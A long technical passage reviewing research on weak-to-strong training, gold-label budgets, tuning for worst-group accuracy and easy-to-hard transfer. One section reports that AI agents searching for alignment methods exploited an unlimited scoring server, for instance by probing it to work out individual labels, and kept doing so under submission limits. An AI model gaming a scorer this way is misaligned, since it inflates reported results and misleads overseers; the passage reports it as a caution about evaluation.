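The comparison slightly favors direct training in one respect. Someone with 20 gold labels per class would not know in advance that adapters are the right variant for AGNews and LoRA for Yelp, and would need validation labels to find out. But Zhu and colleagues consider their results a lower bound for direct training, because task-specific prompts can do better. For example, they cite Zhao and colleagues (2021), who reached 85.9% on AGNews with four labeled examples in total. COSINE needed 20 validation examples to reach 84.2%.

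### Weak labels first, gold labels second

The same gold labels can be used for both tuning and training. Zhu and colleagues first trained on the weak labels, using the gold set to choose the settings, and then continued training on the gold set for a fixed 6,000 steps. Using the labels twice is harmless here as long as nobody reports the first-phase validation score as the finished model's accuracy.

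The second phase improved most models even with five gold labels per class, and it improved plain fine-tuning the most. With it, plain fine-tuning matched or beat COSINE and L2R, which take much more computing time. L2R benefited less and got worse on Yelp and OntoNotes, perhaps because it had already used the gold labels to set its weights. Zhu and colleagues also tried mixing the gold examples into the weak data and filling half of each training batch with gold examples. Both were usually worse than training on the gold examples last.

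The weak labels helped less as the gold set grew. With 50 gold labels per class, or 500 sentences, starting from the weak labels improved on gold labels alone by less than one point on six of the eight datasets. Writing good rules also requires people who know both the subject and how to program, so Zhu and colleagues suggest it may be cheaper to have those people label a few hundred examples.

The gold labels that contradict the rules matter most in the second phase. Zhu and colleagues built gold sets in which a chosen share of the examples had the same gold and weak label. Performance dropped substantially when this share exceeded 70% and was best at around 50%. A random gold set for AGNews, where the rules are right 81% of the time, is well past that point, and random sets for IMDb, Yelp and SemEval are past it by less. Experts can't tell before labeling which examples will contradict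 the rules, but they could concentrate on those where the student and the rules disagree.

These results probably depend on the student starting from a good pretrained model of English. Zhu and colleagues warn that direct training may be less effective in languages without one. They also tested mostly labels from simple rules, and labels from a language model could have errors that are harder to correct with a few gold examples.

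### When weak labels have a price

Zhu and colleagues treated the weak labels as free, but a lab might have to choose between paying for 100 answers from a specialist and 1,000 from less qualified workers. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using a notional price of $1 for a gold label and $0.10 for a weak one. Their weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the student was Llama-3 8B, which is about 16 times as large.

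The student trains first on weak labels and then on gold ones. Each stage has its own validation set for deciding when to stop, with the same kind of labels as its training set. Mallen and Belrose count these validation labels in the budget, so any gold labels used for tuning use up part of it.

They found three regimes, on average over five tasks:

- With up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels, because so few gold labels would have taught the student very little.
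- With $256 to $512, a mixture was best. The student had largely learned what the weak labels could teach it, and the rest of the money was better spent on gold labels.
- From $1,024 on, it was best to buy only gold labels.

The following results are averages over three tasks: choosing a plausible continuation of a text, answering questions about social situations, and reading comprehension that requires common sense. In one version, the student also saw two weakly labeled examples in its prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the best share, assuming the whole budget is spent.

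| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Best weak share of labels | Gold labels bought | Weak share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% | about 135 | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% | about 980 | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% | 4,097 | 0% |

The best share is a share of the number of labels, not of the budget. With a budget of $257, nine out of ten labels should be weak, but they cost slightly less than half of the money. With $1,025, the 30% of labels that are weak cost only about $42, so the best design is close to buying only gold labels.

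The mixture reached 77% for $257 at the lower price of weak labels, while 257 gold labels alone can't have done better than 63%. That was the best result of any design for $257 when weak labels cost $0.50, and the price of weak labels doesn't affect the cost of designs that use only gold labels. The difference was much smaller with two examples in the prompt. Gold labels alone then reached 73% for $257, although this varied by about ten points between runs. The prompt probably brought out abilities the student already had, which would otherwise have taken many training examples.

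Making weak labels even cheaper helped only at small budgets. At $0.01 per label, a $65 budget bought 6,500 weak labels, and accuracy rose from 70% to 74%. At budgets of $257 or more, the lower price did not change the basic method's accuracy.

Direct training did much worse here than in the experiments with rules, where 20 gold labels were enough for it to perform best on the two-class tasks. Several differences could explain this. The tasks require more reasoning than sorting film reviews, and some of the gold labels were used for validation. The weak labels also came from a model that had learned the task from 8,000 true labels. Mallen and Belrose do not count these true labels in the budget, and at $1 each they would cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving them out is reasonable if the small model stands in for human workers who need no such training, but weak labels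 would save less money for anyone who has to build a weak labeler first.

Mallen and Belrose also tested whether it helps to choose which examples get gold labels. After the weak stage, they bought gold labels for the examples on which the student was least certain. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 and made no difference at the other budgets in the table. Choosing examples this way also means that training has to wait for the experts to label them.

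Mallen and Belrose's study does not show whether gold labels would be better used to choose settings for the weak stage, because weak labels always determined when that stage stopped and the gold validation labels affected only the gold stage. The budget also does not count the true labels from two other datasets that they used to tune the learning rates in advance.

### Larger students need fewer gold labels

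The students in these experiments are small by current standards, and the evidence suggests that larger ones need fewer gold labels. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with weak labels that were right 70% of the time. Even 1,024 gold labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 were enough to bring out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten gold labels, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so weak labels were unnecessary at any budget.

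The last result is less certain than the other two, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to answer questions and its fine-tuning service may include its own optimizations. But Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared fine-tuning on true labels with putting five correctly labeled examples in the prompt. Prompting did poorly for most models but competed with fine-tuning on many tasks for the largest ones. They caution that the models had probably seen similar tasks in pretraining, which would make these abilities unusually easy to bring out.

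If this trend continues, a current model may need only a few dozen gold labels for direct training on tasks it can already do. Training would then overtake selection with fewer gold labels. This would not help with tasks the model has not mastered, where it has to learn something new from the gold labels.

### How Burns and colleagues used true labels

Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on the smaller models and on eight of their 22 language datasets. The held-out tasks and GPT-4 therefore give a fair test of whether the chosen settings carry over, but the researchers chose those settings by repeatedly checking results against true labels.

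On the language tasks, a validation set with weak labels determined when training stopped. For chess puzzles and for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the models trained for a fixed number of passes through the data.

On the language tasks, stopping at the best point according to true labels raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points over training to the end and by 10 points over stopping on weak labels. Stopping on weak labels therefore achieved about a third of the possible gain, whereas in the experiments with rules, weak labels were no better than chance. On the preference task, where the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, the best stopping point added around 5 points.

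The gain was largest when the student was much more capable than its supervisor. In those cases, the student often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the training data once. Using gold labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added 15 points of PGR. The gain was only about 5 points with the confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions over the weak labels. The confidence loss therefore makes students less likely to copy their supervisor and also reduces the need for gold labels when deciding when to stop.

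Burns and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are slightly too high. They used the same test labels to pick the best stopping time and to measure the gain, so the winner's curse applies here too.

The differences in accuracy are small enough that a tiny gold set could miss them. If the supervisor is at 60% and the ceiling at 90%, 10 points of PGR are three points of accuracy. If two stopping times differ by that much, and on 10% of examples one model is right and the other wrong, then with 100 gold labels the better model would be chosen about 83% of the time. The expected regret would be about half a point out of the three. Comparing more stopping times would require somewhat more labels.

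Burns and colleagues also tested training on gold labels after weak ones. When they froze the student and trained only a new last layer on gold labels, average accuracy was 72%. It rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the student on weak labels first, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole student on gold labels. As in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training on weak labels first made training on gold labels more effective. But Burns and colleagues did not vary the number of gold labels, so their experiment can't show how few would be enough. They also did not compare this approach with using the same labels to choose a stopping time.

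### What the published scores assume

EleutherAI used weak labels to decide when to stop training its students, and they still outperformed their supervisors on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Their scores are therefore closer to what someone without any gold labels could expect. Gold labels may still have influenced the results indirectly, because EleutherAI used learning rates that Mallen and Belrose, also at EleutherAI, had tuned on gold labels.

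The meaning of a PGR score therefore depends on whether true or weak labels were used to decide when to stop training the student. With true labels, the score shows what a well-chosen stopping time could achieve, and it is about 10 points too high for anyone who has to use weak labels. With weak labels, the score is too low for anyone who has a gold set of a few hundred examples. If two papers made different choices, comparing their scores could easily rank their methods in the wrong order.

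Ten points is also about as much as new methods claim to gain. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to recognize which questions it can answer, and replace the weak labels on those questions with the student's own answers. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student, their method beat the best of six existing ways of training on weak labels by 10.4 points of PGR on science questions (1.0 points of accuracy), 0.5 on yes-or-no questions about a text (0.1) and 8.5 on reading comprehension (0.9). They used the same settings for their method in all experiments, so they did not tune it separately for each task. The method does use true labels, but from datasets other than the one it is tested on.

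A recent project by the AI company Anthropic relied far more heavily on true labels. *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude models, that searched for better weak-to-strong methods. Two human researchers had spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days and 800 total hours of work, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

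Anthropic removed all true labels from the agents' working environment but let them submit predictions an unlimited number of times to a server that returned the PGR. The agents could therefore choose between any number of methods by their performance on true labels and use each score to guide the next attempt. An agent can even use such a server to work out individual labels, by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score goes up or down.

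Anthropic reports that unlimited submissions made it easier for the agents to exploit the scoring. A limit helped only when it was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any more practical limit, the agents spaced out their submissions and found the same exploits. This is an extreme case of how a gold set becomes less reliable as it is reused.

A PGR of 0.97 therefore shows how good a method a search can find when it can score candidates against true labels, but it is little evidence of what the same search would find with 100 gold labels. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production. Overfitting to the scoring labels could cause that, but so could the change to a different model and task.

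## Experiments on group robustness: tuning for the worst group

To test group-robust training, Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the expected background, which is an ocean or lake for waterbirds and a forest for landbirds.

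| Group | Training images | Validation images | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 96.3% |

The counts come from LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, and the accuracies from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. The model's average accuracy is 97.3% when each group is weighted by its share of the training data, but the model misclassifies more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land.

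A model that classified images only by their background would be right on 95% of images like the training images, but on none of the birds with an unusual background. A model that is right on 92% of every group would score three points lower overall. As with the fraud rule, more validation data of the same kind would not change this ranking, although here the class labels are correct. Choosing the model that does better on the worst group also requires group labels, which for Waterbirds means knowing the background of each image.

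Somebody therefore has to know in advance which pattern is misleading. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks that diagnosed pneumonia from metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-rays. Verified diagnoses would not have exposed this unless someone had also compared results between hospitals.

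### Why worst-group accuracy takes more labels

Worst-group accuracy depends only on the gold labels in the lowest-scoring group, which is often the rarest. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 3.5 points for a group of 130 examples and 15 points for a group of seven. Accuracy measured on seven examples can also change only in steps of 14 points.

Scoring all settings on the same examples helps, but not enough when there are few examples from the rare group. Suppose one setting is ten points more accurate than another in that group, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the group's examples. Tuning would choose the worse setting less than 1% of the time with 130 examples, but about 29% of the time with seven, if a coin toss decides ties.

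Finding rare examples also takes a lot of work. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so finding 130 of them would take about 11,000 random images. If the class labels are already known, checking the backgrounds of about 2,600 waterbirds is enough. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) suggests this kind of filtering for very unbalanced data.

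Taking the minimum also biases the score downward, because the lowest of several group scores is often low by chance. The next table shows the average measured worst-group accuracy of two hypothetical models on the full Waterbirds validation set and on a twentieth of it, which has groups of about 23, 23, 7 and 7 images.

| Model | True worst-group accuracy | Average score on 1,199 images | Average score on 60 images |
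|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 80% | 77% | 67% |
| 75% on waterbirds on land, 95% elsewhere | 75% | 75% | 73% |

The first model is better, and on the full validation set it also scores higher on average. On 60 images it scores six points lower than the second model, because any of its four groups can score lowest by chance, whereas the second model's lowest score nearly always comes from the same group. Choosing by worst-group accuracy on a very small gold set therefore favors models with one weak group over models that are equally accurate on every group.

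### Tuning for the average or for the worst group

Liu and colleagues developed a method called Just Train Twice (JTT), which needs no group labels for training:

1. Train a model for a limited number of passes through the data, and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model on the same data, but repeat the listed examples many times.

The first model relies on the background, so many of its mistakes are on birds with unusual backgrounds. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images but 19% of the mistakes. The method has two extra settings, the number of passes in the first step and the number of repetitions in the second. Liu and colleagues settled on 60 passes and 100 repetitions for Waterbirds.

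They chose all settings on the validation set, once by average accuracy and once by worst-group accuracy. They did the same for two other methods that train without group labels. CVaR DRO concentrates on the examples that currently have the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples on which the biased model does poorly. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognize blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

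| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for the average | Waterbirds, tuned for the worst group | CelebA, tuned for the average | CelebA, tuned for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When Liu and colleagues tuned ordinary training for the worst group, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All three robust methods did worse than that when tuned for average accuracy. Tuning JTT for the worst group instead of the average raised its worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Replacing ordinary training with JTT, with both tuned for the worst group, raised it by 14 and 34 points. A method that trains without group labels can therefore still need them for tuning in order to perform well.

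Tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights. In the fraud example, choosing by weak labels also favors the longer training run.

These experiments don't show how JTT would perform with weak class labels. If many labels are wrong, the first model's predictions will often be correct where they differ from the labels. JTT would count those mislabeled examples as mistakes and repeat them up to 100 times.

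### Smaller validation sets

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT for the worst group on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of each validation set. The numbers of rare examples in the table are based on the assumption that each group shrank by the same proportion.

| Part of the validation set | Waterbirds images (waterbirds on land) | Worst-group accuracy | CelebA images (blond men) | Worst-group accuracy |
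|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 (133) | 86.7% | 19,867 (182) | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 240 (27) | 84.0% | 3,973 (36) | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 120 (13) | 86.9% | 1,987 (18) | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 60 (7) | 76.0% | 993 (9) | 82.2% |

Only Waterbirds shows a large drop, when the validation set is cut to a twentieth of its size. The original table's caption attributes this drop to CelebA, but that must be a mistake. The main text is consistent with the numbers, since it describes JTT as still accurate with 119 images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA.

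The regret with 60 images is nearly 11 points, compared with less than half a point when Viakhirev and colleagues chose among eight language-model configurations using 64 shared questions. The regret is larger partly because only about seven of the 60 images show waterbirds on land, and because the settings differ far more in worst-group accuracy than those configurations did in average accuracy.

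The exact point at which selection fails is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues give one result per size, and another random set of 60 images could have led to a better or worse choice. On CelebA, nine images of blond men were enough, perhaps because fewer plausible settings could be mistaken for one another. The accuracy was exactly 81.1% at three sizes, which suggests that the same model was selected each time.

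Even the poor choice made with 60 group-labeled images gave 76.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 62.5% from tuning for average accuracy on the full validation set. Sixty images therefore gave a little over half of the possible gain, and 120 gave all of it.

### When the average is the safer criterion

Tuning for the worst group can do harm. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested both criteria on simulated data with a single input variable and several overlapping groups. Three of its four methods start with one simple predictor for all the data, then replace it within individual groups where another predictor does better. Their main setting determines how much better the replacement has to be.

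They arranged the groups so that the two criteria conflict. A replacement in one large group reduces total loss but worsens predictions for a small group that overlaps with it. Tuning for total loss tends to allow this replacement, while tuning for the worst group tends to prevent it.

Tuning for the worst group improved the worst group's result with 26,000 training points per run, but became unreliable with 260. For one of the methods, a randomized algorithm called Sleeping Expert, the worst group's loss was then higher than after tuning for total loss. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning for the measure that matters in the application if there is enough validation data, and otherwise for the loss over all the data.

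The 260 points are training data, so this is not a threshold for the size of a gold set. The learned predictors also vary more from run to run with less training data, which makes any criterion less reliable.

On Waterbirds, tuning for average accuracy hurt the worst group so much that even a very noisy estimate of worst-group accuracy led to a better choice. When tuning for the average gives a setting only slightly worse than the best, tuning for the worst group offers less benefit and more risk, because a noisy estimate of the lowest group accuracy can pick a setting that is bad for every group. For someone with only a handful of examples from rare groups, the choice between the two therefore depends on how much harm they expect from the misleading pattern.

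### Retraining the last layer on the group labels

The same group labels can also serve as training data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, it rose to 93.7%. The network had evidently learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Their method, deep feature reweighting, replaces only that layer:

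1. Train a network on the training data in the ordinary way.
2. From the group-labeled validation set, take all examples of the smallest group and equally many random examples of every other group.
3. Fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
4. Repeat the last two steps with ten random selections, and average the resulting weights.

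Kirichenko and colleagues used half of the validation set to choose the strength of the penalty and then refitted the layer on all of it. On Waterbirds, the refit had about 500 images for a layer with 2,048 inputs. They compared their results with those published for JTT, which used the same validation labels only for selection. The comparison includes two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to recognize toxic comments, and mentions of religion, ethnicity, gender or sexuality are misleading. All numbers are worst-group accuracies.

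| Training | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | Selection on the validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| New last layer | Training and selection on the validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group-robust training | Training on the full training set, selection on the validation set | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

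Retraining the last layer beat selection by six to seven points on the image datasets and by one to two on the text datasets. On every dataset except MultiNLI, it also did about as well as group-robust training, which needs a group label for every training example. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that anyone who has group labels should train on them instead of only tuning with them, much as Zhu and colleagues argue for clean class labels.

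Retraining also makes the original network's settings matter less. Kirichenko and colleagues trained eight networks on Waterbirds with different learning rates, penalties, batch sizes and image augmentation. The networks' worst-group accuracy ranged from 24% to 77% before retraining and from 88% to 93% afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues found the same for the stopping time. A network they stopped very early had a worst-group accuracy of 13.5% on the validation set, but reached 85.5% on the test set with a new last layer. Networks trained for 20 to 250 passes through the data all reached between 87% and 90%.

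Group-labeled images can be valuable even without the rest of the data. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained all of it on the balanced validation images alone. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, both better than JTT's results. On CelebA, training on about 730 balanced images therefore worked better than using the full validation set to choose settings for a JTT model trained on 163,000 images.

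However, the network must already have learned useful features. On Waterbirds, the 4,795 training images were too few to learn them without pretraining, and a new last layer reached only 53.9%. A network may also lose relevant information before the last layer, so *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers. This significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

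### Seven examples of the rarest group

Nguyen and colleagues independently developed a similar method. They fit the new last layer with group-robust training, so the loss of the worst group determines the weights. They tested it on the same fractions of the validation sets as Liu and colleagues, and compared it with JTT and Spread Spurious Attribute (Nam and colleagues, 2022). Spread Spurious Attribute trains a network on the group-labeled images to predict groups, uses its predictions to label the training set, and then applies group-robust training.

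| Group-labeled images | JTT (selection only) | Spread Spurious Attribute | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 240 | 84.0% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Waterbirds, 120 | 86.9% | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| Waterbirds, 60 | 76.0% | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA, 3,973 | 81.1% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| CelebA, 1,987 | 81.1% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| CelebA, 993 | 82.2% | 86.7% | 87.3% |

With 60 images, seven of them from the rarest group, training on the group labels was 11 to 12 points better than using them for selection. With 120 images on Waterbirds, the difference was only one to two points. Unlike the text experiments, these show no sign that selection becomes better below some size, although Nguyen and colleagues tested nothing smaller than 60 images.

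Seven examples are probably more useful for training than for selection because training gets more information from each one. Selection uses only whether a setting got the example right, while training also uses the values of its 2,048 features.

The results for the new last layer may be somewhat too favorable. Nguyen and colleagues could not spare any group labels for validation at these sizes, so they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the same examples they had used for retraining. They tried four penalties, four learning rates and several batch sizes, and relied on strong penalties to prevent overfitting. They chose the original network by average accuracy on the full validation set, which needs no group labels but does need about 1,200 correct class labels on Waterbirds.

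Their main table gives JTT a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on CelebA, which is almost certainly a misprint and could make selection look better than it was. The same table gives JTT an average accuracy of 88.0%, and an average can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy. The original paper and their own results for a fifth of the labels both give a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%.

The number of rare examples seems to matter more than the total. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the last layer on part of the Waterbirds training set that included only 18 waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with all the images in that part and 87.6% with only 18 from each group. On CelebA, the smaller balanced set did slightly better, with 89.7% compared with 88.9%. Experts who can seek out rare examples can therefore stop labeling common ones early.

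A gold set used to retrain a network's last layer should be kept out of the first round of training. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the last layer on images the network had already trained on, worst-group accuracy was 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA. With separate images, it was around 90% on both. A network can memorize its training images, and their features then no longer resemble those of new images from the same group.

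### Doing without group labels

Tuning invariance methods also depends on the choice of validation data. These methods learn from data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals, and are meant to work in a new one. The validation data can come from the training environments, from one environment held out of training, or from the new environment itself. Only the last option directly measures how well the model works in the new environment, but it requires gold labels from there. If the validation data comes from the training environments, a penalty on misleading patterns can look harmful because those patterns still help there.

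Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared many such methods in a large set of experiments called DomainBed. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most methods did not improve on ordinary training when all of them got the same amount of tuning and the same selection rule. One method can therefore appear better than another because of the labels used to tune it. Liu and colleagues' comparison shows how large this effect can be.

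Other methods retrain the last layer without group labels. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) takes held-out examples with the same mix of groups as the training data and weights them to make the groups more balanced. LaBonte and colleagues tried an even simpler method, sampling equally from each class and ignoring the groups. This leaves no settings to tune, so it requires no group labels for selection either. Their SELF method adjusts the last layer using only examples on which the finished network disagrees with an earlier version of itself. These examples come disproportionately from rare groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

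| Training | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, balanced classes | None | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New last layer, balanced classes | None | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | Selection only | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| New last layer, balanced groups | Training and selection | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

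The numbers for CivilComments are higher than in the earlier table because LaBonte and colleagues measured the worst of four broad groups instead of 16 narrower ones.

Retraining the last layer with balanced classes recovered all of the gain from group labels over the first row on Waterbirds, about 93% on CivilComments and a third on CelebA. On MultiNLI, it did worse than ordinary training with balanced classes. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 69.9% in the first row, 77.9% for a new last layer with balanced classes and 83.0% for one with balanced groups, so balancing the classes recovered about 60% of the average gain. LaBonte and colleagues report that the method achieves 94% of the accuracy possible with group labels, which is higher because it includes the accuracy that a network has without any retraining.

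Only 11% of the comments in CivilComments are toxic, so balancing the classes corrects much of the problem. The classes in MultiNLI are already balanced. On CelebA, balancing makes blond people as common as non-blond people, but only about 6% of the blond people are men.

The perfect result on Waterbirds is misleading because the validation set was built using group information. Half of its waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% in the training data. A user who held out images at random would not have this advantage.

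A fairer test is to hold out part of the training data itself. LaBonte and colleagues split it at random into two parts, trained a network on one and fitted a new last layer to the other, with balanced classes. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points compared with class-balanced training on all the data, although the groups were equally unbalanced in both parts. They had no explanation for this. The method needs no extra labels, so it would be a reasonable baseline for judging how much a small gold set adds.

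SELF recovered about 90% of the average gain. It needs class labels for less than 3% of the held-out examples, in some cases only 20 labels, but LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to choose its settings. They report that 1% of those group labels were enough. On CelebA, that would be about 100 images, including one blond man on average. One example is very little evidence of a setting's accuracy, so SELF probably works about equally well with most of the settings they tried.

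## Transfer experiments: gold labels on easy tasks, targets on hard ones

In most of the experiments so far, the gold labels came from the same kind of examples that the finished model has to get right. But experts may be able to verify only the easier examples. A mathematician can check the answer to a school exercise in seconds but may need weeks for a research problem. The gold set would then contain only easy examples, even though people want the model for the hard ones.

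Easy gold labels could still help with hard items in three ways:

- A model trained on them may learn a skill that also works on hard items.
- The setting that does best on easy items may also do best on hard ones.
- They may show how to recognize wrong weak labels, including labels on items that nobody can verify.

The second is the most delicate because selection depends on small differences between settings, and these differences can shrink, grow or change sign on hard items.

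### How a choice made on easy items can fail on hard ones

If every setting loses 30 points of accuracy on hard items, the best setting on easy items is still the best on hard ones. Selection only fails when some settings lose more than others. Let E be a setting's true accuracy on easy items and H its true accuracy on hard ones. Suppose setting s is the best on easy items and setting b the best on hard ones. The regret on hard items is then

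H(b) − H(s) = [(H(b) − H(s)) − (E(b) − E(s))] + [E(b) − E(s)]

The last bracket can't be positive because s is the best setting on easy items, so the regret is at most the first bracket, which is how much the gap between the two settings changes from easy to hard items. The largest such change over all pairs of settings gives a bound that holds whichever settings win. When easy gold labels are limited, the bound also includes the regret on easy items, and more easy labels reduce only that term.

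Suppose a supervisor is right on 98% of easy items and 60% of hard ones (these numbers are invented). A student that trains for a long time copies the supervisor exactly, while one that stops early makes a few more mistakes on easy items but avoids many of the supervisor's mistakes on hard ones.

| | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Long training | 98% | 60% |
| Early stopping | 96% | 75% |

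With enough easy gold labels, long training is always selected, and the regret on hard items is 15 points. Choosing by coin toss would give an expected regret of only 7.5 points, so a large easy gold set is worse than none. This kind of reversal is plausible for weak labels because copying the supervisor works very well on items where the supervisor is nearly always right.

Even when easy labels rank the models correctly, they can be inefficient. If the second student is replaced with a model that is always right, the new model beats the copy by two points on easy items and 40 on hard ones. To tell the two apart, the gold set needs at least one item that the supervisor gets wrong. If experts label n random items without mistakes, the chance of having no such item is 0.98^n for easy items and 0.6^n for hard ones. Getting it below 5% takes 149 easy labels or 6 hard ones.

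With 30 easy labels, there is a 55% chance that none falls on an item the supervisor gets wrong. A coin toss then decides, so the copy is chosen about 27% of the time overall. The expected regret is about half a point on easy items but 11 points on hard ones. If the supervisor is never wrong on easy items, no number of easy labels is enough.

Experts would need to label only the items on which the two models disagree, about three of the 149 easy ones. Finding suitable items therefore takes more effort than labeling them.

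Labels on hard items can be useful for choosing between models even if they are unreliable. Suppose each item has two possible answers, and experts randomly give the wrong one on 20% of hard items. On the 40% of hard items where the two models disagree, the expert then sides with the better model 80% of the time. By the normal approximation, about 16 labels on hard items keep the chance of a wrong choice at 5%, compared with 114 perfect labels on easy items. The calculation fails if experts tend to make the same mistakes as the supervisor.

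Comparing models' answers on unlabeled hard items puts an upper limit on the regret from choosing the wrong setting. Two models can't differ in accuracy by more than the share of items on which their answers differ. If every other setting agrees with the chosen one on at least 97% of hard items, the regret is at most three points. In the example, the models disagree on 40% of hard items, which suggests that their similar scores on easy items are weak evidence of similar accuracy on hard ones.

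### Training on easy questions

There is much better evidence that a trained skill can transfer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. They used four datasets:

- ARC has science questions for grades 3 to 8.
- MMLU has exam questions, here from high-school and college science, mathematics and computer science.
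- StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts.
- GSM8k has grade-school word problems in mathematics.

They measured difficulty in seven ways: education level, expert rating, type of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how little probability several smaller language models gave to the correct answer. These measures often disagreed about which questions were hard, but models did worse on harder questions under almost every measure.

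The main model was Llama-2 70B, and some experiments also included smaller Llama-2 models and two models from other developers. Training meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, fitting a linear classifier to the model's internal representations, or fine-tuning a small set of added weights. The last two methods used 160 examples.

Their measure resembles the PGR, but its baseline is the same model without any training examples instead of a weak supervisor:

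share of the gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, hard questions, or none. The table gives results and 95% margins of error for Llama-2 70B with examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Easy training questions | Hard test questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
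| ARC | Lowest expert rating | Highest expert rating | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC | Remembering or understanding | Analyzing or evaluating | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1 or 2 facts | 4 or 5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Easy examples recovered between 72% and 100% of the gap, but only the ARC results for grade level and type of thinking are reasonably precise. The margin of error for StrategyQA includes zero. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, although the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.08. Like the PGR, the percentage recovered is unreliable when the gap is small. For example, ten random examples raised accuracy on ARC questions of all levels only from 86% to 92%.

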